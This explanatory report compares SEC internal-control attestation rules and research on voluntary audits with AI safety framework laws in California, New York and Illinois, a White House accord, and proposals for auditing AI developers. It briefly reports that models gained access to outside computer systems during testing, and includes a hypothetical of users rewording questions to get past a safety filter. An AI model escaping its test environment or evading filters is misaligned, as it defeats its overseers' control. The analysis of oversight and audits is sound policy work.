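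Many of these companies are large. Georgiev lists ten that would become exempt because they have filed reports under their own names for less than 60 months, if the rule takes effect on the SEC's illustrative timetable. Their floats total about $274 billion, more than half of it from GE Vernova, an energy equipment company with about 75,000 employees and 2025 revenue of about $38 billion. The list also includes GE HealthCare (with a float of $34 billion), Reddit ($21 billion) and the restaurant chain CAVA ($9 billion). Each of the ten already has an auditor's opinion on its controls.

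The cost argument for exemption hardly applies to a company as large as GE Vernova. Even if an attestation cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.05 percent of the company's revenue.

The argument that new companies need time is also weak here, because GE Vernova and four others on the list are spin-offs, businesses that a listed parent separated and listed on their own. GE Vernova and GE HealthCare were parts of General Electric, and their managers had worked for years inside a company that reported on its controls. Georgiev concedes that a spin-off may need a lot of work to set up its own systems, but these companies have already done it. He calls the effect of the proposal "regulatory 'de-seasoning'" because it would treat a business with long experience of public reporting as new again.

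The exemption would be temporary for companies this large. A company with a float far above $2 billion would need an attestation again once it reached 60 months of reporting, and some of the ten may be close to that already. CFA Institute (2026) notes that they could also keep their attestations voluntarily. But neither size nor inexperience justifies even a temporary exemption for these companies. Georgiev suggests a much shorter wait for future spin-offs above a high size threshold. He also suggests letting companies that are already large accelerated filers keep that status during the transition, which would keep the requirement in place for GE Vernova and the others on his list.

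His broader objection would remain that the proposal makes exemption the permanent default for any company that stays below the new line, whereas the exemption Congress gave new companies in 2012 was temporary and had conditions for ending it. Georgiev also rejects the SEC's point that the affected companies represent little of the market. He argues that existing disclosure rules are meant to inform investors about each company, so good coverage of the market as a whole is not enough. The SEC's figure is useful for judging how much total harm the change could do, but it does not help an investor decide whether to buy shares in a particular exempt company.

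Georgiev also finds it "at best unclear" that Congress's grants of authority to the SEC support the change. He raises the major questions doctrine, under which US courts expect an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it makes a decision of great economic or political importance. The SEC can answer that Congress tied the Dodd-Frank exemption to categories the SEC defines, presumably knowing that definitions change. But Congress wrote that exemption for companies with floats below $75 million, and a $2 billion threshold is more than 26 times as high. If the SEC adopts the rule, a court may have to decide how far its power to define categories extends.

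### Where the proposal stands

The public comment period ended on July 20, 2026. In late August, the securities lawyer Dave Lynn thought it "conceivable" that the rule would be in effect going into 2027, but called finishing it that quickly a monumental task. He expected the SEC to want visible progress before the November midterm elections (Lynn 2026, *Back to School Edition*). On September 1, Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026) reported that the SEC was still weighing the comments. The SEC's regulatory agenda gives no date for a final rule, according to BCLP's *SEC 2026 regulatory agenda continues focus on easing disclosure requirements*.

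The proposal was still pending at the end of October, and no decision to adopt, change or drop it was known as of early December 2026, so the existing thresholds still apply. The SEC has not proposed an effective date, but companies would determine their new status as of the last day of the fiscal year before the rule took effect. If it took effect early in 2027, a company with a calendar fiscal year would determine its status as of December 31, 2026.

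## Companies that buy an attestation they do not need

An exempt company may still hire its auditor to test its controls and publish the opinion. A few hundred companies a year have done so. Their choice is relevant to the debate over exemptions, because a company that voluntarily pays for an attestation presumably expects to benefit from it.

### Why an exempt company might pay

Audit committee members, academics and an audit firm told GAO for its 2025 report that companies sometimes prepare to lose their exemption by paying their auditor to assess their controls. In GAO's sample, audit fees rose by a median of $80,000 in the year before a company lost its exemption. The sample excluded companies that had already obtained a voluntary attestation, so the increase probably reflects these private assessments as well as ordinary growth.

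Other companies buy an attestation to persuade lenders or investors that their controls work. A bank considering a loan to the hypothetical pump manufacturer can read its management report, but the managers who wrote it want the loan. Anyone thinking of buying the company, or new shares in it, has the same problem. A company that has recently restated its accounts may also want an outsider to confirm that it has fixed its controls. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) suggests that small, fast-growing companies that need capital may have the most to gain.

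### When the purchase is informative

Economists would call such a purchase a signal. Lenders can learn something from it only if an attestation costs more for a company with poor controls than for one with good controls. If the cost were the same, both companies would buy an attestation or neither would, and lenders could not tell them apart.

The audit fee alone may not differ enough between companies with good and poor controls to separate them. The main difference is the risk of an adverse opinion, which is much higher for a company with poor controls. *The Valuation Effect and Motivations of Voluntary Compliance with Auditor's Attestation*, a 2012 working paper by Brown, Pacharn and colleagues, models exempt companies' decisions this way.

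Suppose an exempt company reports effective controls and wants to borrow $20 million. An attestation costs $210,000 a year, as in the SEC's estimate. A clean opinion would lower the company's interest rate by 1.5 percentage points, saving $300,000 a year. An adverse opinion would raise the rate by 1 point, costing $200,000. If *q* is the chance of an adverse opinion, then:

expected gain = (1 − *q*) × $300,000 − *q* × $200,000 − $210,000

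The company gains if *q* is below 18 percent.

| Company | Chance of an adverse opinion | Expected gain or loss per year | Buys an attestation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good controls | 5% | $65,000 gain | Yes |
| Poor controls, careful auditor | 60% | $210,000 loss | No |
| Poor controls, careless auditor | 10% | $40,000 gain | Yes |

When the auditor is careful, only the company with good controls buys an attestation, so lenders can treat the purchase as a good sign even before they read the opinion. The company with poor controls will also buy one from a careless auditor, and lenders then can't use the purchase to distinguish the two. Auditors have missed many weaknesses at companies that later restated their financial statements, so lenders have reason to care who the auditor is.

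The signal also weakens if a company can keep a bad result private, as AI developers may be able to do when they commission outside assessments. In the example, the company would then risk only the fee, so buying would be worthwhile at any *q* below 30 percent.

The size of the loan matters too. On a $5 million loan, a clean opinion would save only $75,000, so neither company would buy an attestation. A well-run company may go without one simply because it does not need much capital.

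The interest rates are invented, but research supports the assumption that an auditor's opinion affects the cost of capital. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies on Firm Risk* (Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2009) found that the return shareholders required changed by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points after auditors confirmed a change in the effectiveness of a company's controls.

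### How many companies volunteered

GAO's 2013 report counted the exempt companies that obtained an attestation voluntarily and compared their restatement rates with those of other exempt companies.

| Year | Volunteers | Share of exempt companies | Volunteers that restated | Other exempt companies that restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 80 | 1.3% | 8.8% | 10.3% |
| 2006 | 103 | 1.8% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
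| 2007 | 160 | 2.9% | 7.5% | 9.6% |
| 2008 | 256 | 4.3% | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| 2009 | 435 | 6.9% | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| 2010 | 350 | 5.7% | 4.6% | 7.8% |
| 2011 | 299 | 5.5% | 7.7% | 7.6% |

The jump in 2009 probably had more to do with a deadline than with signalling. The SEC still planned to require attestations from small companies starting in June 2010, and GAO thinks some of the volunteers were preparing for that. The number of volunteers fell after Congress made the exemption permanent in July 2010. The 299 companies that volunteered in 2011 are more interesting because they had no deadline to prepare for.

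Over the seven years, an average of 7.5 percent of volunteers restated their accounts each year, compared with 8.9 percent of other exempt companies. The difference is modest and rests on small numbers. If volunteers had restated at the other companies' rate each year, the yearly counts of restating volunteers would have totaled about 135 instead of 111. Nearly half of that shortfall comes from 2010, and there was no shortfall in 2011.

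GAO counted each restatement in the year the company announced it, even if the error was in an earlier year's accounts. A first control audit can uncover an old error, so an attestation may cause a restatement in the short run even if it prevents others later.

### What companies said they gained

GAO also surveyed companies in the winter of 2012–2013 about the effects of attestation. Its estimates cover companies worth less than $10 billion, most of which were required to get an attestation. The margins of error are up to 15 percentage points. About 80 percent of companies thought attestation had improved their controls, and 73 percent said it had increased their audit committee's confidence in those controls. Fewer saw a benefit to their financial reporting (53 percent) or to their ability to prevent and detect fraud (46 percent).

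Fewer reported the benefits that matter most for signalling. Thirty percent thought attestation had increased investors' confidence in their company, and 16 percent thought it had helped them raise capital. Yet 52 percent said attestation gave them more confidence in other companies' financial reports. Executives may underestimate how much their own investors value an attestation, or they may read other companies' reports more carefully than most investors do.

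Companies that volunteered for attestation were no more enthusiastic about it than the rest. Although they had chosen to buy attestations, 63 percent of the volunteers that answered GAO's survey said the costs exceeded the benefits, and only 19 percent said the reverse. The survey covered companies that had volunteered in any year since 2004, including those that had prepared for the 2010 deadline, so some may have regretted paying for an audit that Congress then decided they did not need. Finance chiefs at two exempt companies that had previously obtained attestations told GAO that they had gained too little for the time and money.

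### Whether volunteers raise money more cheaply

The most direct evidence for a financial benefit comes from a 2013 working paper by Cassell, Myers and Zhou, which GAO summarizes. It found that exempt companies that volunteered for an attestation had a significantly lower cost of both equity and debt than those that did not. This fits the signalling argument, in which buying an attestation gets a company cheaper capital.

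Brown, Elayan and colleagues (2016), in *To exempt or not to exempt non-accelerated filers*, examined how share prices reacted in November 2009, when a House committee approved a permanent exemption for small companies. Share prices of exempt companies fell, but they fell less for those that had already bought an attestation voluntarily. Investors seem to have valued the prospect of an attestation and worried less about companies that already had one. However, the study relies heavily on the reaction to a single announcement, and the exemption was not yet law.

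Evidence from other settings is less favorable. *Cost of Debt for Private Firms Revisited* found that private companies that had their accounts audited voluntarily paid up to 3 percentage points more in interest. Its explanation is that risky companies may be unable to borrow at all without an audit. The study covers audits of accounts rather than internal control, so it does not directly contradict Cassell, Myers and Zhou. But it shows that when lenders demand audits from risky companies, the companies that buy audits can look worse as a group, even if the audit helps each of them.

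In *Internal control reporting and cost of bond financing*, Wang, Wu and Ho studied listed Chinese companies at a time when reporting on internal control was voluntary. They found that bondholders rewarded only the companies they perceived as having better controls and better reports on them.

### Better controls or better companies

None of these comparisons shows that the attestation caused the lower restatement rate or the cheaper capital. The companies that volunteered were probably better to begin with. Brown and colleagues found that these companies were more likely to have effective controls, a Big Four auditor, more analysts following them and stronger performance.

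GAO's figures on audit fees also suggest that volunteers were unusual. In 2011, volunteers' total audit fees averaged 1.22 percent of revenue, compared with 3.41 percent for other exempt companies, even though volunteers' auditors had more work. The most likely explanation is that volunteers had much higher revenue, although two academics GAO consulted could not explain the difference with confidence. Companies with more revenue and stronger performance might well borrow more cheaply even without an attestation.

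One way to separate the two explanations is to follow companies that stop having their controls audited. Krishnan, Krishnan and Liang (2020), in *Internal control and financial reporting quality of small firms*, found that the benefit of control audits to financial reporting lasted for a few years after some companies discontinued them. This result fits both explanations, because the auditors may have prompted repairs that outlasted the audits, or the companies may have been well run all along.

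If volunteers are more reliable, an investor choosing between two exempt companies may not care much why, because the attestation is useful information either way. The reason matters a great deal to a legislator deciding whether to require attestations from everyone. If volunteers get cheaper loans only because buying an attestation sets them apart, a requirement would remove that advantage, since companies with poor controls would have to buy attestations too. The audits might still uncover weaknesses, but legislators could not use Cassell, Myers and Zhou's result to predict cheaper capital for all small companies.

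### The check box on the annual report

A voluntary attestation can serve as a signal only if investors know about it. While the exemption was temporary, exempt companies had to state in their annual reports that they did not need an attestation. The SEC dropped this requirement in 2010, when the exemption became permanent. In 2013 GAO recommended that the SEC consider requiring companies to disclose explicitly whether they had obtained one. GAO estimated that 57 percent of companies worth less than $10 billion favored such a disclosure for exempt companies.

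The SEC replied that investors could easily work this out from the annual report, which shows the company's filer status and includes the auditor's report. GAO agreed that the information was there but thought investors could misinterpret it. GAO had the better argument, since an investor who doesn't know the filer categories might assume that every listed company's controls have been audited, and adding a line to the cover is easy.

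The SEC's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020), the same rule that exempted many low-revenue companies from attestation, added a check box to the cover of Form 10-K and the equivalent forms for foreign companies. Companies use the box to indicate whether the filing includes an auditor attestation. It does not show whether the auditor's opinion was clean, so an investor who reads only the cover could take a checked box as good news even when the opinion was adverse.

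It is hard to say how many investors notice the box. Two representatives of credit rating agencies told GAO that a voluntary attestation would make them more confident in a company's financial reporting, but a third said it might not change the company's rating. As professional readers, they could have found the same information without the box.

McCallen and colleagues found that companies exempted in 2020 rarely bought an attestation voluntarily, and concluded that these companies did not think it was worth the cost. Managers apparently expected that leaving the box unchecked would reduce their company's market value by less than an attestation costs, if at all.

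Managers' choices are an imperfect guide to what investors want, though, because a chief financial officer who knows of a control weakness has a reason to decline an audit that would be worth the money to shareholders.

### What silence tells investors

If only companies with good controls buy attestations, investors might distrust all the others. How much distrust is justified depends on how many companies buy one.

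Suppose 1,000 exempt companies report effective controls, and 90 of them have a hidden weakness. That is 9 percent, close to the estimate by Ge, Koester and McVay. If none of the 90 volunteers, the share of silent companies with a hidden weakness is:

9% / (1 − share of companies that volunteer)

| Share of companies that volunteer | Silent companies | Share of silent companies with a hidden weakness |
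|---|---|---|
| 6% | 940 | 9.6% |
| 50% | 500 | 18% |
| 80% | 200 | 45% |
| 90% | 100 | 90% |

If 6 percent of exempt companies voluntarily buy an attestation, roughly the share in 2011, learning that a company has not bought one raises the estimated chance of a hidden weakness only from 9.0 to 9.6 percent. An investor would learn more from whether the company has losses or files its reports late. If 80 percent bought one, the lack of an attestation would be a serious warning.

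Whether voluntary attestations are rare or common, the situation can sustain itself. A well-run company has little reason to pay for an attestation when few others do, because it loses little by going without. If most companies have one, a company without one looks as if it has something to hide, so a well-run company may pay to avoid that suspicion. The low numbers in GAO's count therefore do not prove that investors would ignore attestations if they were common.

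The absence of an audit does seem to be informative in one narrower case. A company that needs an attestation is allowed to leave a newly acquired business out of the control audit. According to CPA Practice Advisor, a study found that investors view companies that use this option unfavorably, and that these companies are more likely to misstate their accounts in the year after the acquisition. Some may be hiding problems, while others may have bought businesses that are unusually hard to integrate, which would explain both the omission and the errors.

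The SEC's 2026 proposal would make voluntary attestation much more important. Georgiev says roughly 1,600 companies would no longer need an attestation. Many of them are much larger than the volunteers GAO studied, so the fee would be a smaller share of their value, and an auditor has already tested their systems. If most of them kept their attestations, investors could reasonably ask why a particular company had stopped. If most dropped them at about the same time, as the companies exempted in 2020 seem to have done, investors would learn very little from any one company's decision.

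## What AI developers must report and what outsiders must check

An AI developer's safety framework usually names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. It also describes how the developer will test for them and what it will do if a model has them. Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but three states have since passed laws requiring them. Only Illinois also requires an outsider to check whether a developer follows its framework, starting in 2028.

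Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a separate team will spend two weeks before each release testing whether the new model helps with biological weapons. When a rival announces a new product, the developer moves up its own release and gives the team four days. The team finds nothing alarming. The model may be safe, just as the hypothetical pump manufacturer's nine late journal entries were correct, but the developer has broken its promise. The rules that apply determine whether anyone outside the company learns of this.

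### Self-reporting in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, these large developers must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer chooses the limits, tests and safeguards.

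With each new model, a large developer must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. The report must say how far outside evaluators took part, but a developer may report that none did. Every three months, the developer must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

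SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its framework.

These duties are lighter than Section 404(a)'s in one respect, because SB 53 does not require a developer to state each year whether it complied. The developer that cut its test to four days could report that it had assessed biological risk and found it acceptable. A reader would probably assume that the test had lasted two weeks. The report might well be misleading enough to break the law, but the attorney general would first have to learn about the shortened test, most likely from an employee. SB 53 protects employees who report violations.

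A July 2025 draft of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The legislature removed that requirement in early September, shortly before the final votes, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Gluck describes its framework requirements as largely identical to California's. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report most safety incidents and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also requires large developers to register with the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules. The act doesn't require an outside audit, and it has no whistleblower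 protections of its own, so an employee who knew about the four-day test would have less protection in New York than in California.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, includes the audit that California had dropped. The law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), calls the audit a significant step beyond California's and New York's laws. The three laws are otherwise very similar. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed their common approach as the basis for a de facto national standard. If developers write one framework for all three states, the Illinois auditor will in effect check the same document that people in California and New York read.

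The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers above the same $500 million revenue threshold to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. The audit covers the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

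That section requires the developer to comply with its own framework, so the auditor will mostly check the developer's own promises. If the developer had promised only four days of testing, the auditor would have no deviation to report. The developer could also shorten the promised testing period just before the test, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Readers would at least see the change, but a developer that expects an audit has a reason to promise less or to word its promises more vaguely.

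The Act requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have experience working with experts on frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee cannot depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as a public company does. The Act does not expressly stop an auditor from checking safeguards it helped design, though the audit report must describe any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit.

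The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, although the developer may insist that it read sensitive documents on site or take no notes. The auditor must report whether the developer "has substantially complied" and describe and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail and explain how it did the audit. The auditor would report the four-day test if it found it and thought it material. The Act does not define a material deviation, so two auditors could honestly disagree about whether ten missing days count as one.

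The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a copy, and must send the copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must normally describe what kind of material it removed and why. The Act allows these redactions even when state officials ask to see the report. A developer could probably justify removing the questions it used to test for biological weapons, but would have more trouble justifying why it removed the number of days.

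The penalties are small relative to the developers' revenue. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to publish a required document, making a banned false statement and not following the framework. The smallest developers the audit rule covers have $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue, although fines for several violations could add up. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. A false statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. This exception protects honest mistakes but also gives dishonest developers a possible defense.

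The Act sets no penalty for careless auditors and does not provide for anyone to license or inspect them. This could be its most serious gap, since inspections seem to have made auditors of public companies report more weaknesses. In Illinois, the main check on a lenient auditor will be what the public can learn from a redacted report.

### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The name follows an executive order of the same day that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord followed disclosures by several of the companies that their models had gained access to outside computer systems during testing.

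The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail. The accord set no dates, but on December 3, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the White House published deadlines for each layer. The table lists them as reported in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The last column gives the nearest equivalent at a public company.

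| Layer | What the developer promises | Deadline | Equivalent in financial reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats | Plan by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 | Internal control over the accounts |
| Internal team | Make sure the controls work and the company fixes any problems | In place by December 31, 2026 | Management's own tests, or internal audit |
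| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by December 31, 2026 | Auditor attestation |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 | Audit committee |

On paper this resembles the arrangement at a large public company, but the order of the deadlines is odd. The developers must hire their auditors a month before the deadline for settling the minimum standards for the controls, so the auditors may at first have no agreed standard to test against. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, as Stan points out, so a board committee could meet in January to review compliance before its auditor has found anything.

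The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated the work as complete.

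Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may do the assessments, what makes them independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a demanding evaluator while another hired the firm that had designed its safeguards and gave it a narrow task, and both would have kept their promise. Desai's company sells AI assurance, so it would benefit from rules that favored established assessors, but the objection is sound. It is weaker in Illinois, where the law at least bans financial interests between developer and auditor and requires the auditor to disclose its methods.

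Under the accord, the auditor also reports its findings to the board, and none of the four layers requires the developer to publish them. If the auditor discovered the four-day test, the directors would hear about it but the public might not. This reporting arrangement is closer to internal audit than to attestation, because it gives outsiders less information.

State law may still give the promises some legal force. A developer that falsely claimed its auditor had found every safeguard working could be making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 bans. But the accord probably can't replace the Illinois audit, because it is voluntary. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules only if that document requires substantially equivalent audits.

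### The AI rules beside Section 404

The table compares the two parts of Section 404 with the AI rules. California and New York share a column because their rules differ little on these points.

| | Section 404(a) | Section 404(b) | California and New York | Illinois, from 2028 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | Outside bodies, through a recognized control framework | The same bodies, with the PCAOB setting the rules for the audit | The developer, on topics listed in the law | The developer, on topics listed in the law | The developers |
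| Who says whether the company complied | Management, every year | The auditor, every year | Nobody has to | The auditor, every year | The internal team and the auditor, to the board |
| Who tests | Management, staff or consultants | The accounting firm that audits the accounts | The developer | An outside auditor | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator |
| Who inspects the tester | Nobody routinely | The PCAOB | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely | Nobody |
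| What a false report can cost | SEC fines and bans for executives, and lawsuits | PCAOB discipline and lawsuits for the auditor | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeats in New York | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for the developer | Nothing under the accord itself |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act come closest to Section 404(a), but they are weaker. Even a company exempt from auditor attestation has an outside auditor who may come across a weakness in its controls. Neither state law puts a comparable outsider inside an AI developer. Some developers invite outside evaluators to test their models, but an evaluator who sees only the finished model has no particular reason to ask how long the company's own team spent on it.

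Some of the accord's signatories, including Meta and Nvidia, are large public companies whose auditors already attest to their internal control every year. Those opinions cover only financial reporting, so a company that skipped every test in its safety framework could still receive a clean opinion, unless the omission led to a material error in its financial statements.

### Whether to start with disclosure alone

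*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's approach in SB 53. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in methods that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Because most of the expertise is inside the companies, SB 53 lets them design their own precautions and makes them disclose the evidence, so that legislators can write better rules later. Government bodies are supposed to verify what the companies say.

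The history of Section 404 partly supports this argument, since small companies benefited from waiting while the SEC and the PCAOB rewrote their instructions. An auditor examining an AI developer today would have even less guidance. The auditor might spend months confirming that documents existed, then issue a clean report that customers mistook for proof that the models were safe. A few years of published frameworks could show which promises are specific enough to audit.

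Cost was the main justification for the exemptions from Section 404(b), but it is a much weaker reason to exempt AI developers. All three states apply their main framework duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. If an audit cost $2 million a year, a hypothetical and fairly generous figure, that would be about 0.4 percent of revenue for a developer just above the threshold. The greater burden may fall on the few employees who understand both the models and the safeguards, since they would have to spend time explaining their work to the auditor instead of improving it.

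The main weakness of disclosure alone is that it produces good evidence only if the disclosures are accurate and reasonably complete. When a developer reports that it tested for biological risk and found little, legislators learn something about the model if the test was thorough. If it was the four-day version, the report may mislead them, and they cannot tell which test was run. A developer may also have broken its framework without noticing, and a ban on false statements does not help with that. The record of Section 404 gives plenty of reason to expect such omissions.

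Officials can in principle fill the gap, but under SB 53 they mostly receive summaries that the developers write. Ziosi concedes that California still has to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The case for disclosure is therefore a better argument for delaying audits than for omitting them. Illinois has roughly done this by giving developers and auditors about 18 months between the signing of the law and the first audits. The Act does not assign anyone to write standards, so it is unclear whether anyone will use that time to do so.

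California has also considered a voluntary scheme. Under Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the state would approve private groups, called independent verification organizations in later drafts, and developers could choose to have one check their work. One clear advantage over the Illinois law and the accord is that the state would decide who was fit to do the checking. The last day for passing bills in that two-year session was August 31, 2026, and the bill is not known to have become law.

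A voluntary scheme might work better for AI developers than it has for exempt public companies, few of which buy an attestation. Only a handful of companies are leading AI developers, and six companies have already promised to hire an auditor. If five of them published a credible report, customers would have good reason to ask the sixth for one. That pressure depends on publication, and the accord lets each developer decide whether to publish.

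## What an outside opinion on an AI safety framework can state

An auditor in Illinois will have to say whether a developer substantially complied with its own safety framework, while an auditor under the White House accord assesses whether the developer's controls work. A developer could get a clean opinion on one of these points and an adverse opinion on the other at the same time. If it announced that it had passed an audit, its customers would need to know which point the audit covered.

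### Four opinions about one promise

An outsider could give at least four opinions about a developer and its framework.

| Opinion | What the auditor states | What the auditor has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Report opinion | The developer's own compliance report is fairly stated | The report and enough evidence to check it |
| Compliance opinion | The developer followed its framework | What the staff did |
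| Safeguards opinion | The safeguards work | The model and its safeguards, including under attack |
| Adequacy opinion | The framework, if followed, would keep risks acceptably low | The framework and evidence about the risks |

The framework in the earlier example promises two weeks of biological-weapons testing by a separate team before each release. Suppose it also requires the developer, if a model proves dangerous, to add a filter that blocks harmful answers and to check the filter against a list of 500 known questions. The developer also publishes a yearly report on whether it did all this. In each case in the table below, everything not mentioned went as it should.

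| What happened | Report | Compliance | Safeguards | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team tested for only four days, and the developer's report admits it | Clean | Adverse | Clean | Clean |
| The team tested for two weeks and the filter stopped all 500 questions, but users get past it by rewording them | Clean | Clean | Adverse | Doubtful |
| The test and the filter worked, but the framework lets hundreds of employees use new models for months before any test | Clean | Clean | Clean | Adverse |

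In the second case the framework is doubtful because a developer can follow it exactly and still release a filter that fails.

Auditors of public companies face a version of the first distinction, but their direct opinion on the controls covers much of what the other three opinions cover for an AI safety framework. The SEC defines a material weakness, so the auditor judges both the design and the operation of the controls against a standard the company did not write. An AI developer largely sets its own standard, so a clean compliance opinion establishes that the developer met the standard but not that the standard was good.

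Outsiders can attempt an adequacy opinion without permission because frameworks are public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades them in percentages. One provider scored 10 percent on third-party replication of its safeguard tests because its framework gave no detail on process or methods and used outside experts only as a supplement. Such grades depend on the graders' criteria and cannot show whether a developer follows its framework.

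### How a compliance review could work

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how an outsider could reach an opinion on whether a company complies with its safety framework. It leaves the question of whether the framework is adequate to a separate kind of review, and it mainly covers voluntary reviews.

No existing type of firm is an obvious choice to do the review. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms high on compliance work, reputation and handling secrets, but low on AI expertise. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research, which test advanced models, know AI well but have never done a compliance review. A law firm might keep its findings under attorney-client privilege, which would appeal to the developer more than to the public. Two firms could share the work, but it may then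 be unclear which one is responsible for a mistake.

The evidence ranges from organization charts to internal reports, staff interviews and technical records. An organization chart would show that the developer has a separate testing team, but only an interview or the test logs would show that the team had four days for testing. Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
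|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and evaluation firm | Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | How the company says it is organized | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also evidence of daily practice and technical records |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Effect of noncompliance | No delay | Some actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
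| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist review would probably miss the four-day test, and the public would not hear about the test even if the review found it. This review gives outsiders little beyond the developer's word. The "more ambitious" package is the first that resembles an attestation.

Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to make employees more careful and to reveal problems that staff have not reported to their managers. Evidence that a developer kept its promises might also reduce the pressure on rivals to rush, since some developers define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released. These expectations come mostly from research on audits in other fields, because there was little experience with AI developers.

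An outside review takes staff time, incurs fees and creates a risk of leaks. One study counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Employees may also keep quiet for fear of retaliation, and a reviewer who wants to keep a large client may be too lenient.

Vague promises are harder to audit. Anthropic's 2025 framework said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before some decisions, so no reviewer could find that it had broken this promise. Homewood and colleagues suggest naming the conditions that would trigger a consultation, which would make the promise easier to audit but also easier to break.

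### Confirming the developer's own tests

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, starts from the tests instead of the promises. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes "confirmatory" assessments, in which outsiders check how a developer tested a model and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. They can do this in three ways:

- rerun some of the tests (replication)
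- ask whether a test measures the dangerous ability or only, say, general knowledge of biology (methodology review)
- trace the argument from the results to the claim that the model is safe (holistic review)

Rerunning the four-day test might expose a scoring error, and a holistic reviewer might conclude that four days of results cannot support a confident claim. Either finding would be useful, but an assessor could do both jobs well without learning that the framework promised a two-week test.

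The Forum says that assessors may confirm that evaluations "match internal requirements", which is close to a compliance opinion on the testing. But its report excludes regulatory compliance assessments and lets developers decide when outside assessment is appropriate. The report is a better guide to a safeguards opinion than to the audit Illinois will require.

### How confident the auditor can be

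Two auditors can give the same opinion on very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell the difference. Each level gives auditors all the access of the level below it, plus more.

| Level | Access | Time | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of the model from outside, some internal documents, a few interviews | Weeks to a few months | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
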